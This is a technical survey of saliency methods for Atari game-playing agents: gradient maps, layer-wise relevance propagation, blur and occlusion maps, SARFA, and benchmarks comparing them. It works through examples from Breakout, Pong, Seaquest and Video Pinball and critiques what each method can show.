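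| Game | Rewards used in training | Score visible | Score hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | True rewards | 360 | 259 |
| Breakout | Reward model | 142 | 90 |
| Seaquest | True rewards | 1,746 | 934 |
| Seaquest | Reward model | 712 | 540 |

The test of agents trained on true rewards is close to the experiment that Zahavy and colleagues had proposed. With the score display hidden, these agents scored 28% less in Breakout and 47% less in Seaquest, whereas hiding it should have helped if the display were mainly a source of overfitting. The paper gives a single figure for each condition, so some of the difference may be chance. The Breakout averages are also below the 432 points in the first wall, so they are little evidence of how the agents play the second.

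When the score disappeared, performance fell less for the Seaquest agents trained with the reward model than for those trained on true rewards, even though the reward model had relied heavily on the score display. Michaud and colleagues concluded from such cases that a large change in a network's output does not necessarily lead to a large change in behaviour. The same caution applies to DQN's saliency maps. Testing whether the score affects DQN's play requires changing only the digits while a trained agent is playing, as later researchers did in Amidar.

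## Tracing outputs back to pixels, 2015 to 2023

The saliency maps in *Graying the black box* marked the pixels that affected DQN's predicted value, but a pixel can affect the value in two senses. The value may be sensitive to the pixel, changing a lot if the pixel becomes slightly brighter, or the pixel may contribute a large part of the current value. Researchers have measured sensitivity with gradients and contribution with layer-wise relevance propagation, and the two methods can produce very different maps of the same network.

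### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient of a Q-value with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the Q-value changes as the pixel gets brighter. One backward pass through the network computes it for every pixel, using the same calculus that training uses to adjust the weights. Gradient maps usually show only the size of the gradient, so they do not distinguish pixels where brightening would raise the Q-value from those where it would lower it.

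Suppose a network has two pixels, no hidden layers and a single output:

*Q* = 5*x*₁ + 2*x*₂

Brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). On the current screen, *x*₁ is black and *x*₂ is white, so the Q-value is 2.

| Pixel | Brightness | Gradient | Contribution to the Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| *x*₂ | 1 | 2 | 2 |

A gradient map would highlight pixel *x*₁, because brightening it by 0.1 would add 0.5 to the Q-value, even though the current Q-value comes entirely from *x*₂. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) likewise distinguishes sensitivity analysis, which explains a local variation in the output, from decomposition, which tries to explain the whole output.

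In DQN, the gradient also depends on the screen. A hidden unit outputs zero when its total input is negative, and the gradient through it is then zero, even if a larger change to the screen would switch the unit on. A gradient map can therefore miss the effect of removing a whole object. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) introduced blur-based maps, which use larger changes to the screen.

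### Two streams in Enduro

Wang and colleagues used gradient maps in 2015 to compare the two parts of their dueling network. It has the same convolutional layers as DQN but then splits into two streams, each with its own 512 hidden units. The value stream outputs one number, *V*, for the state. The advantage stream outputs a number, *A*, for each action. The network combines them as

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *V*(*s*) + *A*(*s*, *a*) − (average of *A*(*s*, *a′*) over all actions)

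If the network just added *V* and *A*, it could add 5 to *V*, subtract 5 from every *A* and produce the same Q-values, so neither stream's output would have a fixed meaning. Subtracting the average *A* prevents this by making *V* the average of the Q-values, which is a little lower than the state value (the highest Q-value) whenever the Q-values differ. The remaining term measures how much better or worse each action is than the average.

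For the driving game Enduro, Wang and colleagues mapped the gradient of *V* and the gradient of *A* for the action that the advantage stream rated highest. In one of the two moments they showed, no car was immediately ahead. The value stream was sensitive to the score and to the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear, while the advantage stream responded little to any part of the picture. In the other moment, a car was close in front, and the advantage stream responded to it.

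The two outputs should depend on different pixels because a distant car and a close one affect the Q-values differently. Suppose steering left, going straight and steering right all have a Q-value of 10, and a car appears on the horizon. The driver has plenty of time to avoid it, so all three might fall to 9.5. *V* falls by 0.5, but the differences between the actions are still zero. If the car is just ahead, the Q-values might be 9, 3 and 9. Going straight is now 4 below the average of 7, and the car's position determines which action is bad.

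The agent needs only the advantage stream to choose an action, so the score digits could influence the predicted value through the value stream without affecting how the agent steers.

Two selected moments are too few to show how consistently the streams respond to different parts of the picture. The design did help the agent play, though, as the dueling network scored higher in 43 of 57 games than a single-stream network of similar size that Wang and colleagues trained in the same way.

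An ordinary DQN has no separate streams, so each of its Q-values combines the value of the state with the merit of the action. Huber, Limmer and André (2021) warn in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* that evaluations of saliency maps should account for this ambiguity. In Seaquest, where the gap between the Q-values of the best two actions is tiny compared with the state value, a map of the highest Q-value may mostly show what makes the state valuable. To learn why the agent prefers "up" to "down", a researcher could map the gradient of the difference between their Q-values, which cancels any part they share.

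### Sharing out a Q-value layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides an output's value among the input pixels. It first gives the output unit a relevance equal to its Q-value. It then divides this relevance among the units in the layer below, according to how much each contributed, and repeats this for each layer down to the image. Each step preserves the total, so the relevances of all the pixels add up to the Q-value.

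If unit *i* has activation *x*ᵢ and a connection of weight *w*ᵢⱼ to unit *j* in the next layer, its contribution is *z*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢ*w*ᵢⱼ. The basic rule is

*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) × *R*ⱼ

where *k* runs over all the units that feed into *j*. A common variant replaces every negative contribution with zero. The table works through both rules for one unit with a relevance of 6 and three inputs.

| Input | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Relevance, basic rule | Relevance, positive contributions only |
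|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 3 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −6 | 0 |
| Total | | | 1.5 | 6 | 6 |

Under the basic rule, A gets 2/1.5 of the relevance, or 8, and C gets −6 because it lowered the unit's activation. The positive rule gives the same total but doesn't show C's influence. The choice between such rules depends partly on which works better in practice. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that a rule with some negative relevance worked well on one image classifier, while the positive rule was more stable on a deeper one.

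In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to networks they had trained with DeepMind's 2015 method. They traced the highest Q-value back to the screen, using the positive rule in every layer except the first. In the first layer, that rule would give no relevance to black pixels, which have a brightness of zero and make up most of an Atari screen. They therefore divided each first-layer unit's relevance among its pixels in proportion to the squared weights, regardless of brightness. This spreads relevance over the whole 8-by-8 patch that the unit covers, including any empty background.

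The positive rule has a more serious problem. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) found that the maps it produced for image classifiers hardly depended on the weights in the networks' later layers. For a picture of a cat and a dog, the map meant to explain "Persian cat" was almost identical to the one for "King Charles Spaniel".

This happens because the positive rule only mixes positive shares. Suppose one output sends 90% of its relevance to the left half of a layer and 10% to the right, while another output does the reverse. If each half of every layer then passes 70% of its relevance to the same half of the layer below and 30% to the other half, the 90–10 split becomes 66–34 after one layer, 56–44 after two and 53–47 after three. The other output's split approaches 50–50 from the opposite side, so the two maps become hard to tell apart.

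Sixt and colleagues did not test Atari agents. DQN has only five layers, so its maps may lose less information than those of the much deeper classifiers. Still, the maps for "left" and "right" in Breakout could look very similar, and neither would then explain why the agent chose one over the other.

### The ball, the paddle and the tunnel

Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to track what Breakout networks responded to during training. They trained six networks for 200 epochs of 100,000 updates each and saved a copy after every epoch. They then had a fully trained network play for 2,000 frames and took 500 early and 500 late frames from its play. Every saved copy processed these same frames, so changes in the LRP maps came from changes in the network. The early copies also processed screens with tunnels, which they would rarely have reached in their own play.

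For each object, the researchers calculated a relative relevance:

*r* = (relevance on the object / total relevance) × (area of the frame / area of the object)

An object with average relevance per pixel has an *r* of 1. If the ball's region covers 0.5% of the frame and gets 5% of the relevance, *r* is 10. The tunnel region consisted of the cleared parts of the leftmost and rightmost columns of bricks, so the measure ignored gaps in the middle of the wall.

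Relevance on the ball rose first, before the networks could play even moderately well. Relevance on the paddle followed a few epochs later. Relevance on the tunnel began to rise after roughly 40 to 50 epochs and levelled off at about epoch 80. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggested that the convolutional filters learn to pick out moving objects early, while the upper layers take longer to turn this information into good moves. They described the growing relevance of the tunnel as a shift in strategy.

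The maps of a trained agent's play followed a similar order. At the start of a game, nearly all the relevance was on the ball, and the paddle became relevant only briefly, as the ball fell close to it. After the ball reached the third row of bricks and sped up, the leftmost column became relevant too. Once the tunnel was open, a cloud of relevance remained above the wall, even when the ball was below the wall. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote that this cloud "clearly reveals the agent's strategy".

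A simpler explanation for the cloud is that the network associates the tunnel with reward. LRP divides up the entire Q-value, most of which is usually the same for every action. An open tunnel is likely to bring many quick rewards, so a network that predicts return well should respond to it wherever the paddle moves next. Relevance on the tunnel is good evidence of this association, but weaker evidence that the network uses the tunnel's position to aim.

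It is also hard to tell whether the relevance belongs to the tunnel or to the bricks beside it. The tunnel's pixels are black, so they get relevance only because of the special rule for the lowest layer. A column of bricks is less than five pixels wide in the network's downscaled input, while a first-layer filter is eight pixels wide, so a filter that responds to the edge of a neighbouring brick can spread its relevance into the tunnel.

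When Lapuschkin and colleagues repeated the analysis with gradients, the tunnel no longer appeared in the results, and the maps highlighted the area around the ball more than the ball itself. They explained that gradients indicate where the ball would have to be to change the prediction most steeply, and concluded that LRP gives a clearer picture. That picture may not be more accurate, however. The tunnel may matter in a way that tiny changes in brightness cannot reveal, or the relevance LRP assigns to it may come partly from the method's propagation rules.

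### Network size and replay memory

Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared three network designs. The smallest had the same convolutional layers as the 2015 DQN but no 512-unit hidden layer.

| Network | Convolutional layers | Hidden units before the output | Ball and paddle | Tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 design | 3 | 512 | Relevant early | Becomes relevant |
| 2013 design | 2 | 256 | About five epochs later than in the 2015 design | Rises in two stages to a higher level |
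| Small design | 3 | None | Relevant very early | Stays unimportant |

The small network followed the ball with the paddle but returned it only about three times out of four. Its design may explain why. Each unit in the third convolutional layer covers only one region of the screen, and the network computes each Q-value as a weighted sum of these units' activations. It can represent how the ball and paddle are placed when both are within one region, but it has no later layer to combine a paddle at the bottom with a gap at the top. It also played too poorly to gain much experience with tunnels, so the comparison does not separate the effect of its design from that of its limited experience.

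The size of the replay memory affected when the tunnel became relevant. With a memory of 50,000 past moves, the tunnel's relevance began to rise earlier but rose gradually, and it ended lower than with DeepMind's setting of one million. With five million, it rose later, more abruptly and further. Lapuschkin and colleagues attributed the delay to short, clumsy games from the start of training, which stay longer in a large memory. A small memory discards them quickly but holds too few examples of skilled play.

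These results fit the view that the agent learns tunnelling gradually by experiencing its rewards. An agent that worked out the benefit of a tunnel by reasoning about how the ball bounces would depend less on a large stock of past games.

### The deadlock after a lost ball

When fully trained Breakout agents fail to launch a new ball, a relevance map can easily suggest the wrong explanation. Lapuschkin and colleagues recorded one such case without the random moves that normally free the agent. Relevance on the paddle peaked about ten steps before the deadlock, when the agent moved the paddle right to meet the falling ball, with a smaller peak when the ball went past. The paddle ended up half hidden at the right edge of the screen, and the network kept choosing "right".

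Because the paddle could not move any further, the picture stopped changing, and the agent was stuck in the kind of loop DQNViz had found. It launched a new ball only when the paddle was near the centre or a random move pressed the fire button.

Relevance on the paddle was very low during the deadlock, and the researchers concluded that the model had lost track of the paddle. But relevance on the paddle was also low in ordinary play unless the ball was close, and there was no ball during the deadlock. The network may have detected the paddle and still assigned the highest Q-value to the wrong action.

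### Nudging the table in Video Pinball

In Video Pinball, players normally keep the ball in play with flippers at the bottom of the table. They can also nudge the table, but nudging it too much causes a "tilt", which the game penalises. The agent steered the ball entirely by nudging and never caused a tilt. The maps showed no noticeable relevance for the flippers at any point in the game.

The agent first nudged the ball towards a pipe at the top right and sent it through four times. Each pass scored points and changed an icon at the bottom of the screen, and the fourth earned an extra ball. During these passes, the maps highlighted the icons. After the fourth, the screen flashed white, the relevance moved from the icons to a pipe at the top left, and the agent began sending the ball through that pipe repeatedly. Passes through the left pipe earned the same points and increased a bonus that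 the game awards when the ball is lost.

Lapuschkin and colleagues called this "highly strategic behavior" in which the agent secured an extra ball, then built up its bonus. The training rules cast doubt on that account. DeepMind's 2015 agents learned to predict return only up to the next lost life, and reward clipping reduced any bonus to +1. If this agent trained under the same rules, neither the extra ball nor a larger bonus increased its predicted return. The points for each pass explain why it used the pipes, but not why it changed pipes after the fourth pass.

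The icons could explain how the network changed its behavior at the right time. With only a quarter of a second of input, it cannot count passes through a pipe, but it can respond to a display that shows the count. The relevance assigned to the icons makes this plausible, and editing the icons during play would test it.

The researchers also asked whether the agent was cheating. They concluded that nudging was a clever way to maximise reward under this version's rules, though a real pinball machine would probably tilt after a few strong movements. They expected the agent to do well only until someone updated the game to prevent excessive nudging. The skill may therefore depend on one detail of the software, and readers could not tell this from a high score alone.

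### What the maps add to recordings of play

The maps are most informative about networks that cannot yet play. A recording of a Breakout network early in training shows only missed balls, but the relevance curves suggest that the network had already begun to respond to the ball. This could help a designer decide whether a weak agent has trouble detecting objects or choosing moves.

The maps add less to recordings of skilled play. Lapuschkin and colleagues argued that a map shows from a single game that the Pinball agent ignores the flippers, while an observer would have to watch many games to notice. A log of the agent's actions would also show that it never used them. Beyond that, the map shows that the flippers' pixels had little influence on the predicted value, which is unsurprising because the flippers never moved.

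Some changes during training are visible in the Q-values alone. The researchers measured the difference between the highest and lowest Q-values as a fraction of the highest. After two epochs of Breakout training, this fraction fluctuated with no clear pattern. After 200 epochs, it stayed close to zero except when the ball had fallen far enough for the next move to matter. Like the Pong graph, this measurement is more direct evidence about the agent's choices than the maps are.

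Their study of image classifiers used maps more convincingly because it tested what a map suggested. One map suggested that a classifier recognised horses by a source tag in the corner of many horse photographs. Removing the tag greatly weakened the classification, and adding it to a picture of a car led the classifier to label the picture a horse. For the Atari agents, the researchers relied on maps and recordings of play.

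In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) extended the relevance curves to four learning methods, including DQN, and checked their main results with other kinds of saliency map. They state that the curves alone cannot establish whether an agent uses the highlighted features, so they also test the agent's behaviour.

### Attention built into the network

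Some networks produce a map of weights as part of each decision. Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019), in *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, added a module that multiplies the features at each location by a learned weight. Their agents used PPO, not Q-learning. One version matched the ordinary network in Breakout, with 624 points against 618, but its maps were coarse. Another gave sharper maps and scored 532. This version's weights were high at the end of a newly opened tunnel in Breakout, and around the oxygen bar in Seaquest when oxygen was low. The researchers also compared several designs with recordings of human eye movements, and none was clearly the best match. Itaya, Yamashita and colleagues (2023), in *Action Q-Transformer*, modified Rainbow, a successor to DQN, to produce separate weights for the state value and for each action. In one Breakout frame, the weights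 for "left" and "right" were high on the corresponding sides of the paddle. Itaya and colleagues concluded that the agent was aware of where each action would take the paddle. The weights alone do not justify this, because a high weight only lets information through, and later layers may not use it. The features at each location also combine information from the surrounding area, so a high weight does not identify a single object. To test whether an object under a high weight explains the agent's choice, researchers have to change the object and see whether the choice changes.

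## Blurring parts of the screen, 2017 to 2026

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus and colleagues blurred one small region of the screen at a time and measured how much the agent's outputs changed. Their agents used A3C rather than DQN and had a recurrent layer that carries information from each frame to the next, whereas DQN receives only the last four frames. Other researchers later used the same method on DQN and compared it with several alternatives.

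### From a blurred patch to a map

To blur one region, the program mixes the original frame *I* with a blurred copy *A*:

blurred frame = *I* × (1 − *M*) + *A* × *M*

The mask *M* is highest at the chosen point and fades out over several pixels, so the picture is blurred near that point and almost unchanged elsewhere. Greydanus and colleagues moved the mask across each 80-by-80 frame in steps of five pixels, producing 256 blurred versions.

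An A3C network outputs a score *z*ₐ for each action, which it converts into a probability, and an estimate *V* of the return. For each blurred version, the program computes two numbers:

policy score = ½ Σ (*z*ₐ − *z′*ₐ)²

value score = ½ (*V* − *V′*)²

The sum runs over all actions, and *z′* and *V′* are the outputs for the blurred frame. The policy scores are shown as a blue map and the value scores as a red one.

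A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change in brightness, while a blur can smear a ball until its position is unclear. But blurring plain background changes nothing, so the maps cannot show that an agent relies on a region being empty. The game also never produces a partly blurred screen, and *Exploratory Not Explanatory* warns that a network's outputs may not be meaningful for such images.

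### The winning shot in Pong

The Pong agent beat the console's player in more than 95% of games, often with a shot that its opponent could not return. Greydanus and colleagues first thought, from watching it play, that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed high, but they changed their minds after seeing the maps. As the ball approached, the agent's outputs responded to its own paddle and hardly at all to the ball, then almost entirely to the ball after the shot.

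Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked because the ball and the opponent behaved predictably. They took this as evidence that the agent had overfitted to one opponent, and wrote that watching the agent play could not have revealed this.

The low score for the ball has another possible explanation. The method blurs only the current frame and leaves the agent's memory of earlier frames intact. These agents received one frame at a time, so they already had to rely on memory to tell which way the ball was moving. If the ball is moving in a straight line, its last two positions are enough to work out where it is now. An agent could therefore depend heavily on the ball's position and still respond little when the ball is blurred in one frame.

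Greydanus and colleagues also tested the memory by shrinking all its values by 1% and measuring the change in the policy. In both Pong and Breakout, the policy changed most just before the ball hit the paddle. They cautioned that the policy might be most sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. The result is compatible with the memory supplying the ball's position. Blurring the ball over several consecutive frames would better test whether the agent needs to see it.

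Recordings of play can reveal a repeated shot without any map. In *Visual Rationalizations in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Atari Games*, Weitkamp, van der Pol and Akata (2019) trained another A3C agent on Pong. After the first round, it won every point the same way. It hit the ball high, so that the ball bounced down past the opponent, then retreated to the bottom right corner. It scored 21 in each of 100 games. A half-trained version averaged about 15, and its maps, made with a gradient method, followed the ball.

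### Aiming in Space Invaders and tunnelling in Breakout

In Space Invaders, the maps suggested that Greydanus and colleagues' agent picked out individual invaders rather than firing indiscriminately at dense groups. The policy map highlighted an invader first, then the agent fired at it and the value map highlighted it too. The maps of half-trained agents instead highlighted the bunker above the cannon, and the researchers described these agents as shooting upward without aiming.

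The policy map is more relevant evidence of aiming, because a value estimate should respond to an invader that is about to be hit whether the agent aimed at it or got lucky. The researchers chose their examples from three episodes of 2,000 frames. They did not report how often the agent hit the highlighted invader, which would have tested their account directly.

In Breakout, the value map showed little activity early in the game, although Greydanus and colleagues had expected possible tunnel sites to matter from early on. Twenty frames later, the far left of the wall became prominent and stayed so for the next 70 frames. They described this as entering a "tunneling mode" that could begin or end within a single frame.

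The value score may make the change look more abrupt than it was, because it squares the difference that blurring makes to the predicted value. If blurring the left wall changes that value by 0.1 at first and by 0.3 later, the score rises ninefold, from 0.005 to 0.045.

As training progressed, the policy map came to highlight the ball and paddle, while the value map highlighted the upper left corner. Like the relevance maps of DQN agents, the value map links the tunnel to expected reward but does not show that the agent uses the tunnel's position to aim.

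### Agents with the answer on the screen

Greydanus and colleagues tested the method on a case where they knew the answer. They trained new agents to imitate an expert agent in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. For one group, "hint pixels" at the top of each frame marked the expert's most likely action. A control group saw random hints, so it had to use the game itself. After three million frames, all the agents scored at least as well as people, and the researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play.

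In all three games, the maps gave the hint pixels high scores only for agents that had learned from useful hints. This shows that the method can detect when an agent depends on a small visible feature, and that it does not highlight the same feature when it is useless. This was an easy case, though, because the hints were separate from everything else and directly gave the right action. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) point out in *A Differentiable Atari VCS* that Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps only in this case, where they had inserted the important feature themselves.

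Greydanus and colleagues then showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one that relied on hints and one from the control group. The students watched the plain videos first, then the same videos with saliency maps. Each time, they said which agent they thought had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Plain video | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that relied on hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
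| The control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

Seven more students gave the right answer after seeing the maps. Without maps, about two-thirds of the students thought that the agent with useful hints mainly used the ball, but with maps, the same proportion named the hint pixels. Everyone saw the maps on a second viewing, and no comparison group watched the plain videos twice, so some of the change could have come from familiarity. But students' written comments generally attributed the switch to seeing that the first agent relied on "the green dots".

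### Explaining weak agents

The researchers also made maps for three games in which their agents played worse than people. In Ms. Pac-Man, several partly trained agents responded to the corridors but not to the ghosts or to Pac-Man. In the igloo-building game Frostbite, the agent responded to the goal at the top of the screen instead of the ice floe it needed to jump to. In the driving game Enduro, it responded to distant mountains instead of a car it needed to avoid.

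For Ms. Pac-Man, Greydanus and colleagues suggested that the agent ignored ghosts because being caught brought a reward of zero, not a penalty. But a caught player loses the points it would have collected later, so an agent that predicts return can still learn to avoid ghosts. They could have tested their suggestion by adding a penalty, retraining the agent and checking whether the ghosts became important to it and its score improved.

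Such untested explanations were common. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* reviewed 46 claims from 11 papers that were based on saliency maps and found further experimental evidence for only three of the claims.

### Changes in value and changes in choice

Whether a map explains an agent's choice depends on which outputs the score uses. Suppose a DQN gives three actions Q-values of 5.0, 4.9 and 2.0, so it chooses the first. Blurring one patch lowers all three by 1. The state value falls from 5.0 to 4.0, which gives a value score of 0.5, but the agent still chooses the first action.

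Blurring another patch changes the Q-values to 4.85, 4.95 and 2.0, so the agent now chooses the second action. The state value falls only from 5.0 to 4.95, so the value score is 0.00125. The map would show the first patch as 400 times as important as the second, even though only blurring the second patch changes the agent's action.

Summing the squared changes in all the Q-values, as in the policy score, does not solve the problem. The two patches would score 1.5 and 0.0125. A3C's separate policy and value outputs help, but its policy score has a similar weakness. Adding the same amount to every *z*ₐ produces a positive score even though the action probabilities don't change.

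### Masking whole objects

*Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced maps that score whole objects instead of patches. The program finds each object by comparing the screen with stored pictures of ghosts, pellets and so on. It then paints over one object at a time in the background colour and computes

object score = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s* without the object, *a*)

for the action *a* that the agent chose. The result has a sign. An object with a positive score raises the predicted return, so the paper calls it "good". Removing a "bad" object, such as a threatening ghost, would raise the Q-value.

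A screen with one ghost missing looks more like a real game screen than a partly blurred one. But the method can only score objects that someone has supplied a picture of. It would miss a gap in the Breakout wall, for example, because a gap is not an object to erase.

The sign also doesn't show why an object changes the prediction. A positive score for a diver in Seaquest could mean that the network predicts that the agent will collect the diver, or that divers tend to appear in states with many sharks to shoot. The object score compares two of the network's predictions, and both could be wrong about the game.

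In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) tested object maps with 40 people. The agent was a variant of Double DQN that received the locations of recognised objects as extra input. In the first task, participants watched a five-second clip of Ms. Pac-Man and judged whether three maps came from the same clip. They were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy rose from 56.5% in the first half of the task to 65.5% in the second.

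The second task was to predict Pac-Man's next move. All participants saw a clip, then half saw three ordinary screenshots and half saw three object maps. The map group answered correctly 58.0% of the time and the screenshot group 56.5%, which was not a significant difference. Results varied widely between situations. In one, 75% of the screenshot group expected Pac-Man to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of the map group correctly predicted that it would continue down towards some pellets.

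Iyer and colleagues suggested that maps would be most useful when an agent does something people would not expect. The cherry example fits this, but it was one of only three situations where the groups differed significantly, and in one of those three the screenshot group did better. The map group did not also see the screenshots, so the study did not test whether a map would help someone who can already see the game normally.

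### Scoring only what affects the chosen action

Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, proposed a score called SARFA that is meant to leave out changes in the general value of the state. It first converts the Q-values into relative values that add up to 1:

*P*(*s*, *a*) = exp *Q*(*s*, *a*) / Σ exp *Q*(*s*, *a′*)

where the sum runs over all actions *a′*. Lowering every Q-value by the same amount does not change *P*. The first part of SARFA, called specificity, is Δ*p*, the drop in *P* for the chosen action after the blur.

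The second part, relevance, reduces the score if the blur also rearranges the other actions. The program calculates their relative values without the chosen action, before and after the blur, and measures the difference *D* with the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It then combines the two parts:

*K* = 1 / (1 + *D*)

SARFA = 2*K*Δ*p* / (*K* + Δ*p*)

This is the harmonic mean of *K* and Δ*p*, so the score is low if either is low. The table shows four scores for the earlier example, where the original Q-values were 5.0, 4.9 and 2.0, and adds a third blur.

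| Q-values after the blur | New choice | Value score | Squared change, all actions | Drop in the chosen Q-value | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, 3.9, 1.0 | First | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4.85, 4.95, 2.0 | Second | 0.00125 | 0.0125 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 5.0, 4.9, 5.5 | Third | 0.125 | 6.125 | 0 | 0.30 |

SARFA is the only one of the four that scores the second blur above the first. The third blur could represent hiding a ghost that blocks the third path. The object score for the ghost would be zero because hiding it does not change the Q-value of the chosen action, even though the ghost is why the agent did not take the third path.

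SARFA's relevance term lowers the ghost's score from 0.37 to 0.30, because hiding the ghost changes the relative values of the other two actions. Puri and colleagues intend this reduction. In their chess examples, they do not want to highlight a pawn merely because removing it would make some other move attractive. But explaining why an agent turned left and not right often requires mentioning what was wrong with turning right.

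The score also depends on the units of reward. If training had counted every reward as 10 instead of 1, the Q-values in the second row would be ten times as large and SARFA would rise from 0.09 to 0.63, even though the agent would make the same choices. Scores from different games are therefore hard to compare, even with the same method.

Puri and colleagues tested SARFA mainly on chess. Forty players each tried to solve 15 puzzles, some with a map that highlighted the pieces that influenced the computer's move.

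| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.7% | 78 seconds |
| SARFA | 72.4% | 67 seconds |
| Greydanus and colleagues' score | 40.8% | 71 seconds |
| Drop in the chosen Q-value | 24.6% | 102 seconds |

SARFA's maps helped players, but players did worse with the other two types of map than with no map. The paper's text describes the last type as marginally better than no map, but its figures contradict this. In another test, three expert players marked the pieces they considered important in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's maps agreed with their choices better than the other maps did.

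Both tests measure how well a map matches good chess reasoning, so a faithful map of an agent that played for bad reasons would score poorly. For Atari, Puri and colleagues showed only example frames from the A3C agents in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*. SARFA's maps were more focused in those frames. Having fewer bright areas makes a map easier to read, but not necessarily more accurate.

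### Features that duplicate each other

SARFA changes one region at a time, and Puri and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring dependencies between features can produce incorrect maps. For example, if a network can use either of two indicators to detect low oxygen, its prediction might fall only when both are hidden. Hiding one at a time would then have no effect, so both would score zero.

Shapley values, a method from game theory, deal with this by averaging the effect of hiding a feature over every order in which the features could be hidden. Hiding the first indicator has no effect, and then hiding the second lowers the prediction by 1. Reversing the order swaps these effects, so each indicator has an average effect of 0.5. Puri and colleagues proposed combining SARFA with methods that change several features together, including one based on Shapley values.

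The exact calculation quickly becomes impractical, since 256 patches can be hidden in 2²⁵⁶ combinations. Programs have to sample the combinations or group the pixels into a few objects. Neither approach would solve the memory problem in Pong unless the hidden features included the agent's memory as well as the current frame.

### Five methods on four games

Huber and colleagues compared five methods on DQN agents they had trained on Breakout, Space Invaders, Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite. Two were Greydanus and colleagues' blur method and SARFA. A third, occlusion, covers a small square with a plain colour and measures the drop in the chosen action's Q-value. The other two, RISE and LIME, hide many parts of the screen at once. RISE applies random masks and gives each pixel a high score if the Q-value tends to be high when that pixel is visible. LIME divides the screen into segments, hides different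 combinations of them and fits a simple model that predicts the Q-value from which segments are visible.

They first tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, starting with the output layer and working back, and made new maps at each stage. A map that barely changes cannot explain the trained agent's decisions. Most of the methods passed, but the blur method's maps changed little when only the output layer was random.

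Changing the blur to black circles made little difference. Using only the chosen action's Q-value, instead of the changes in all the outputs, largely fixed the problem. The linear output layer suggests a reason. If a blur changes the hidden activations by Δ*h*, it changes the Q-value of action *a* by *w*ₐ · Δ*h*. For random weights with an average of zero and a variance of σ², the sum of the squared changes over *m* actions is, on average,

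*m* × σ² × ‖Δ*h*‖²

A map made with a random output layer will therefore tend to show how strongly each blur disturbs the hidden layer, whatever the weights are. The original map will look similar if the trained weights respond about equally to most disturbances. A score for one action keeps the sign and direction of *w*ₐ · Δ*h*, so it depends much more on that action's weights.

The second test checked whether the pixels a map ranked highest influenced the output. Huber and colleagues started with a black or randomly coloured screen and restored the original pixels 84 at a time, beginning with those ranked most important. If the ranking was good, the output for the original action should recover quickly. They measured this recovery by the area under its curve, averaged over 1,000 states for each game.

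They measured two outputs: the Q-value, which mainly reflects the value of the state, and the advantage, which reflects how the action compares with the others. The table gives the results for screens that started out black. Higher scores are better, but they are comparable only within a row.

| Game and output | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
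| Ms. Pac-Man, Q-value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.47 | 0.53 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Breakout, Q-value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 6.12 | 2.13 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 3.25 | 0.51 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
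| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The LIME column uses one of three ways of dividing the screen. SARFA was best for the advantage in every game except Breakout, where LIME did better. Occlusion and LIME were best for the Q-value. In Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite, the blur method was only slightly better than ranking pixels at random.

None of the SARFA maps that Huber and colleagues looked at highlighted the score display, while maps from the other methods regularly did. Both kinds of map could be accurate, but for different outputs of the network.

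The rankings changed when the screen started with random colours instead of black. RISE then did best for the Q-value in most games. For the advantage, no method in the main comparison beat a random ranking in Frostbite or Space Invaders. Huber and colleagues traced part of this to the settings of occlusion and SARFA, which both covered parts of the screen in black. When they switched occlusion to grey, its Q-value result in Ms. Pac-Man rose from 0.54 to 2.98 on randomly coloured screens but fell from 3.08 to 0.32 on black screens.

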